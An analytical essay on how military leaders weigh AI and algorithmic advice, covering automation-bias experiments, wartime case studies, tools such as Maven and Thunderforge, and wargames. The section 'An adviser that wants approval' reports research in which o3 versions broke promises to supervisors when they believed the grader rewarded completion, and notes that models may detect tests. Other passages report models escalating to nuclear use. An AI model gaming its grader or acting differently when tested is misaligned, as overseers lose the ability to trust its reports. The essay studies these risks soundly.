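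### Over-reliance in national security

Soldiers and sailors have made fatal mistakes both by trusting automated systems and by disregarding them. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, partly because the automated system misidentified the aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, although their combat system showed it climbing rather than diving to attack.

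Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated systems. It includes acting on a bad recommendation and failing to act because the system gave no warning. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

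Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's mistake, in which people learn enough about AI to trust it before they learn its limits. That is plausible, but the advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer did not always mean relying on AI too much. Participants had also averaged only 53 per cent in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to keep their first answer. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

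In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey participants 18.2 per cent.

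The gap is large, but military education may not be the cause. The cadets all attended one American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the gap, and the Pakistani trial is a reason to doubt that it did.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, which the researchers had randomised, and the cadets could not verify it. In a real headquarters, giving more weight to a tested adviser would be sensible.

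Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed aversion to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That number is probably misleading, because the advice was correct in only about half the trials. Taken literally, it would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations. The count appears to include everyone who kept their original answer, even if it already matched the advice. Cadets had been right in 77 per cent of practice rounds, so most of them probably had nothing to correct.

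There is less evidence on serving officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. He showed them descriptions of systems that varied in several features, so that he could estimate how much each feature affected their trust. Their trust depended on a combination of the system's technical performance, how commanders would use it and who would oversee it.

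These officers evaluated descriptions rather than acting on advice. Lushenko had warned in a 2023 article that officers can approve the use of AI systems they do not trust. If so, asking officers how much they trust a system is a poor way to predict whether they will follow its advice.

### What the experiments leave out

Most participants use an adviser only once, for less than an hour. Fifteen forecasts in a laboratory are too few to show whether a long relationship like Churchill's with Cherwell would teach a leader when an adviser is reliable or lead him to stop checking the advice.

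The participants also had no department to defend, whereas Harris would have lost bombers if Churchill had accepted the Admiralty's figures. In a large organisation, other people decide what the adviser sees and how its answers reach the commander. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation "integrators" and argue that researchers have neglected them. Experiments that show advice directly to participants leave out the integrators.

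The stakes in these experiments were usually tiny. In Dietvorst's first study, choosing the model's forecasts over one's own was worth an average of 40 cents. Higher stakes do not necessarily stop people from overruling an algorithm badly, since the bail judges did so in decisions that mattered. War can also add constant time pressure. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that officers facing a large number of decisions will approve AI recommendations in bundles or without proper scrutiny. They support this with reasoning and some reported examples but did not test it in an experiment.

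Researchers in these experiments can score advice because they know the right answer. Müller and colleagues point out that nobody can do that for a decision to start a war. A leader who follows bad advice may never get the feedback that made Dietvorst's participants abandon their model, and one who rejects good advice may never learn what following it would have achieved.

These experiments also do not show how people treat an adviser whose reasoning they cannot follow. The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, and the admissions officers had the same facts about each student as the model. Dietvorst's models never cut people's errors by much more than half. Dietvorst and colleagues supposed that people would keep using an algorithm many times more accurate than they were, even after seeing it err, but did not test such an algorithm.

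## What the cases imply for acting on superhuman AI advice

The table compares eight of the cases on four conditions that might make advice easier to accept.

| Advice | Cheap trial possible? | Quick results? | Could the recipient follow the reasoning? | Independent adviser with access? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned flying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adopted; squadrons flew more |
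| Shallow depth charges | Yes, once fuses existed | Within months | Yes | Yes | Adopted late; worked, but below forecast |
| Larger convoys | No | No | Yes | Yes | Adopted; probably helped |
| Ground refuelling for B-47s | In part | No | Yes | Yes | Accepted, partly carried out; no war tested it |
| 190 more aircraft for the Bay of Biscay | No | Within months | Yes | Yes, but so had its opponents | Refused; a smaller force roughly matched the forecasts |
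| Bombers without turrets | In part | Within weeks | Yes | No | Withheld; result unknown |
| No more troops for Vietnam | No | No | Yes | With McNamara, not Westmoreland | Request cut, strategy unchanged |
| Japan's simulated cabinet | No | No | Yes | One briefing | Set aside; Japan lost the war |

The recipients could follow the reasoning in all eight cases, so that condition cannot explain why some advice succeeded and some did not. The conditions that best match adoption are the advisers' access and independence. All four pieces of advice that commanders accepted came from advisers who had both, as did only one of the other four. But if they made no difference, a match this good would still occur by chance about one time in 14, and checking four conditions makes finding such a match more likely.

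The match also depends on judgments made by someone who knows how each case ended. RAND depended on Air Force money, so a stricter judge might deny that it was independent. The refused advice also would have made someone powerful give something up. The Bay of Biscay plan would have taken bombers from Harris, and peace with the United States would have meant withdrawing Japan's army from China. Eight hand-picked cases cannot separate the effect of weak access from the effect of someone powerful standing to lose.

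The two clearest successes, planned flying and shallow depth charges, were both tested in trials that took few resources. This is partly because people learn that advice was good through trials and quick results. Removing the turrets might have saved more lives than either, but nobody tried it.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Superhuman advice comes from a system that outperforms the best human experts on the question, so those experts may be unable to judge the advice by their own reasoning. This matters much less when the advice is checkable, meaning the recipient can use proof, trial or quick results to find out whether it is correct without trusting the adviser.

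Mathematics has a clear example. Some maps use polynomial formulas to send each point in a space to another point. The Jacobian conjecture is that if such a map is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole, so it never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026, work by the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three dimensions.

The mathematician Terence Tao gives the map's formulas in three lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog, What's new. A reader can first calculate the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point. It is −2 everywhere, so the map is reversible near every point. The reader can then check by arithmetic that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). The map is therefore not reversible as a whole, and the conjecture is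 false.

Finding the map was much harder. Tao counted 1,299 coefficients in the determinant that all had to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 to adjust, so he thought brute force was highly unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians later explained geometrically why the map works, but nobody needed the explanation to believe the result. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it with separate proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement.

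Officers can check some military advice in the same way. If an AI system proposes a strange order for loading ships, a staff officer can confirm that everything fits and arrives in time. If it warns that two tank corps will meet on one road, as Reinhardt found in his rehearsal for the Meuse, the officer can look at the map. But while one counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, confirming that a timetable works doesn't establish whether another plan is better or what the enemy will do.

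### Trust earned by scoring

Forecasters can't confirm a hurricane forecast when they issue it, but they can measure its error within a week. The US National Hurricane Center updates its forecasts every six hours during a storm, so a model soon has a track record. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the centre began using AI models in late June 2025. Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and in 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of the blends it uses to predict storms' paths and strength.

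*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that before Hurricane Isaias struck in October 2026, conventional models first predicted landfall in south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. Forecasters rely on DeepMind's model without knowing why it is right, and Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, told Meszaros that this way of working "makes us a little uncomfortable".

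The forecasters still do not defer to it entirely. It predicted Isaias's strength less accurately than the centre's blend did, despite its good record on paths. Individual models can also change their predictions wildly from one run to the next, and specialists decide which ones to believe.

Scoring works here because forecasts are frequent and do not change a storm's course. If a system gives better advice than experienced officers 60 per cent of the time, it takes about 150 separate comparisons to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing its record from chance. A supply headquarters might collect that many in a month, but no general fights enough comparable campaigns to do so.

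It may be impossible to prove strategic advice correct or to score it. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Identifying a vehicle in a photograph is a puzzle, and predicting what an enemy commander intends is closer to a mystery. Pfaff points out that the best available plan may fail and that a plan based on a spurious pattern may succeed.

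He proposes that commanders judge how well the whole team of people and machines adapts over repeated decisions. That is sensible in a campaign with news every day, but it helps little with a single decision to go to war. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that data on combat are scarce and that deception can distort them, so a system may have had little good evidence to learn from.

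### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts can sometimes learn to understand advice that looks wrong at first. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program's play that were missing from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

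In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn to h6, which weakens the position of Black's king. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White then gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop together worth six. White comes out better with the pawn on h6, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved.

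The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before they studied AlphaZero's solutions, and afterwards 24 of 51 new puzzles based on the same ideas, still fewer than half. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have improved simply because they started looking for stranger moves.

There is better evidence from Go that access to a strong program improves human play. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of Korean players who had no access to such a program while serving in the army. They did not improve significantly, but their peers with access did.

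A grandmaster can check why a pawn move matters by putting the pawn back on its original square and seeing that the sacrifice then fails. A general would have to run the equivalent test in a simulation, which already contains someone's assumptions about how the enemy fights.

### AI planning aids in military use

The US military's main planning aid is Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system marks possible targets in satellite and drone images, then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike a chosen target. Users can compare the options by time, distance and fuel. Language models in the system help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop alternative plans. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026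 war with Iran.

Every US combatant command now uses Maven, and the Pentagon is extending it to supplies, readiness and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Some of its functions are much easier for an officer to check than others. An officer can recalculate a fuel requirement, but can't check an estimate of an enemy's intentions that way. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, and the same is true of evidence that a system works.

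Other systems work on whole plans. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Thunderforge, which the Pentagon ordered for its Indo-Pacific and European commands, drafts operation plans and automatically wargames them. Its AI agents also criticise plans and look for weaknesses the planners missed. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reports that the Indo-Pacific command tried parts of the system in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage. Criticism may be the safest use of such a system, because an officer can often confirm a flaw once it is pointed out.

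The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human staffs in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, in 2025, people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets. AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, though not all of them would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). In the third, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable, compared with 97 per cent of the best AI tool's, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

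The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, so a typical one presumably did worse. The figures measure whether a plan could work, which depends on factors such as fuel, timing and routes. Software may already be better than a staff at that part of planning, but the experiment did not show that it is better at deciding whether to attack.

### Language models in wargames

Tests of language models on larger decisions have been less reassuring. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline and much more aggressive in games with one.

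These models were playing leaders rather than advising them, and no people played the same games for comparison. The rules offered nuclear strikes as moves, which may have made nuclear use seem more normal. A 2024 experiment led by Max Lamparth compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models agreed on much of the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected what they did.

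Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested advice more directly in 2025 by giving seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others. The models often recommended milder action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain.

These experiments show that a headquarters could change the strategic advice it receives by changing its software supplier, perhaps without noticing, although they don't show which recommendations were wrong. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the rates may be out of date. A headquarters would have to repeat the tests on the model it uses.

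### Reasons to defer

Experts who overrule a more accurate system usually do worse than the system, as most of the bail judges did. In *The Future of Operations Analysis in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Alderson (2026) warns that even expert users can't be relied on to recognise a bad recommendation. He cites a study in which nurses did 53 to 67 per cent better with an AI's most accurate predictions and 96 to 120 per cent worse with its most misleading ones. If he is right, a general who personally approves every recommendation may add delay without much protection.

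Delay can also do harm, as Coastal Command's year-long wait for a shallow fuse showed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September 2026 that "the way we've always done it is the most risky course of action", Defense One reports. He is right that keeping an old method is a decision, and sometimes a bad one. But as a general rule, his argument supports adopting Paxson's turboprops as much as Blackett's convoys.

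### An adviser that wants approval

In Dyson's account, Basil Dickins had a plot of the Frankfurt bombing redrawn to look better before Harris saw it. An AI model can also learn to produce work that pleases whoever judges it. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

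In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

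| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. The experiment shows that ordinary training for ability can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it believes will score well. A finished planning aid might behave differently, because the versions tested had no safety training and the researchers had planted the beliefs.

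Harris could have asked for the original plot, and Dyson had seen what Dickins did, but someone who receives superhuman advice may have nothing equivalent to look at. The problem is also likely to be worst for advice that can't be checked, because a grader that can't tell whether a strategy is good can only reward strategies that look good.

A commander could try a simple version of the experiment by asking the same question twice, once implying that he favours an attack and once that he opposes it. He should distrust the advice if it changes, but he learns less if it stays the same, because a capable model may detect the test. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training partly to avoid this problem.

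### Shared errors, enemies and values

Agreement between AI advisers can be misleading. If three independent advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If all three are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, however convincing their agreement looks. Tizard and Blackett were useful critics of Cherwell because they did not share his assumptions.

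The Pentagon has already depended on a single supplier. Anthropic's models provided Maven's language functions on classified networks, and a senior official complained in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", as CSIS reports. Using several suppliers should help, but their models may still share errors if they were trained on similar data. The hurricane centre's approach is better because it combines AI models with models based on physics.

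An enemy can also look for the mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. It won more than 97 per cent of games by luring KataGo into blunders, although it did not play Go well. Human experts could learn the method, and it worked against other superhuman programs. Years of excellent results against ordinary opponents had not revealed the weakness. Dönitz never found the best answer to large convoys, but an enemy who could buy or steal a copy of an AI adviser could search for the best answer to its advice before the war.

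Some decisions also depend on values, which better forecasting does not settle. Even if an adviser had told Churchill exactly how many French civilians the railway raids would kill and how many days they would delay the German divisions, he would still have had to decide how many deaths a day's delay was worth. A leader can defer to the adviser's forecast and still make that value judgment himself, provided he can see where the adviser has already made one. Paxson's team made one when it counted a lost crew as a training cost. A commander should therefore ask whether the recommendation would change under a different measure of effectiveness.

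### A worked decision rule

Suppose an AI system advises a navy to send its supply ships by a route that its officers consider reckless. If the advice is right, the navy will save 20 ships over the next year. If it is wrong, the navy will lose 60 more than it would have on the old route. Switching is worthwhile only if the chance that the advice is right is greater than:

60 ÷ (20 + 60) = 75 per cent

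The navy can estimate that chance from the system's track record in cases where it contradicted the officers. Suppose the system has made 1,000 similar recommendations, of which 952 proved right. It agreed with the officers on 900, and 882 of those were right. It contradicted them on the other 100, and 70 of those were right. Since the reckless route contradicts the officers, the navy should use 70 per cent rather than the overall rate of 95. On average, switching the whole fleet would therefore lose the navy four ships (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4).

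The navy could instead send a few ships by the new route for three months. Suppose this trial costs the equivalent of one ship and gives the right verdict nine times in ten. There is a 63 per cent chance that the advice is right and the trial supports it (0.7 × 0.9), and a 3 per cent chance that the advice is wrong but the trial supports it anyway (0.3 × 0.1). With nine months left, the possible gain has fallen to 15 ships and the possible loss to 45:

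0.63 × 15 − 0.03 × 45 − 1 = 7.1 ships

The trial is therefore worth running, although the navy should have refused to switch the whole fleet without it.

If the decision is easy to reverse, the navy may not need a trial. Suppose it could recognise a mistake and return to the old route after losing only five ships. The advice would then need a 20 per cent chance of being right (5 ÷ 25) to be worth following, and switching at once would gain 12.5 ships on average, more than the navy would gain by waiting for the trial. But the navy has to notice the mistake in time, which is hard if losses are so few that a bad month could be due to chance.

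The more harm a mistake would do, the more reliable the advice must be. If a mistake would do 100 times as much harm as success would do good, the advice needs a 99 per cent chance of being right. Being right in all 40 of its past disagreements with the officers would not show that a system was that reliable, because a system that was right 93 per cent of the time would have a run like that about once in 20. The navy would need about 300 disagreements without an error, all on questions similar to the present one, and no such record exists for a nuclear crisis.

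But refusing advice is not always the cautious choice. Suppose a new enemy weapon would sink 20 more ships on the old route. Following the advice would now save 40 ships if it is good and lose 40 if it is bad, so the threshold falls from 75 per cent to 50. If the navy has no time for a trial, it should then switch without one.

The calculation holds only if the system behaves the same when the stakes are high as it did when people were scoring it. If the model's answers were optimized for the grader's approval, its 70 successes are poor evidence of what it will recommend when its inputs suggest that nobody can grade the answer.

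### Where the analogy fails

None of the wartime advisers was superhuman. Blackett had counted something the admirals had not, but he did not know more about convoys than all of them. Once he explained his argument, they could follow it and look for mistakes. The cases therefore cannot show how commanders treat advice that no human understands, and the reasons to defer to an adviser who is much better than the experts may be stronger than these cases suggest.

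Churchill came closest to that position, since he could not judge Cherwell's figures on German housing himself. But Tizard and Blackett could, and they found the errors. There may be no human who can do the same for superhuman advice. A second AI system could check it instead, and would be most useful if it could reduce the dispute to one assumption that a person can check, such as whether half the bombs will hit a town. If it could not, the leader would be no better placed than the judge John Singleton, who had to weigh the claims of experts he could not check.

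An AI adviser is easier to examine than Dickins was, because a staff can ask a model the same question 100 times, each time with a different commander to please. Testing a model on old campaigns is less useful. Its training data probably includes their outcomes, so a fair test needs events that happened after it was trained.

AI tools also produce far more advice. Coastal Command's scientists wrote reports slowly enough for officers to argue about them. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Officers will read only the few that the software ranks highest, so the ranking determines which advice they consider. A sound but strange plan ranked 40th would never reach the commander,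 even though nobody had decided to withhold it.
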